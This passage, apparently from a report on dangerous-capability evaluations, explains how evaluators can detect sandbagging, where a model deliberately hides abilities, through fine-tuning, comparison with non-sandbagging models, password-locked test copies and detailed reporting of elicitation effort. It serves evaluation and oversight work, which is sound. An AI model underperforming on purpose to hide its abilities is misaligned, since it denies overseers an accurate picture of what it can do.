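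None of these controls shows why the model hadn't used its knowledge before. Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so the evaluator should give the same training to models known not to be sandbagging, for comparison.

If fine-tuning produces no gain, the evaluator can check whether the method works by trying it on a password-locked copy of the model. Clymer recommends also trying it on copies that hide the ability in other ways.

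Along with the score, evaluators should report how many examples they used, who could write them, how much computation the training took, how many training runs they tried and how many attempts the model had at each question. Scores after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples are more useful than a final score alone, because they let a reader judge what attackers with different resources could achieve. They can also help to show whether the model already had the ability, although a model can learn a short new rule from very few examples, as the measures of information showed. A negative result needs the same details, because failing to make a model dangerous with ten examples is little evidence that an attacker with a million dollars to spend would also fail.
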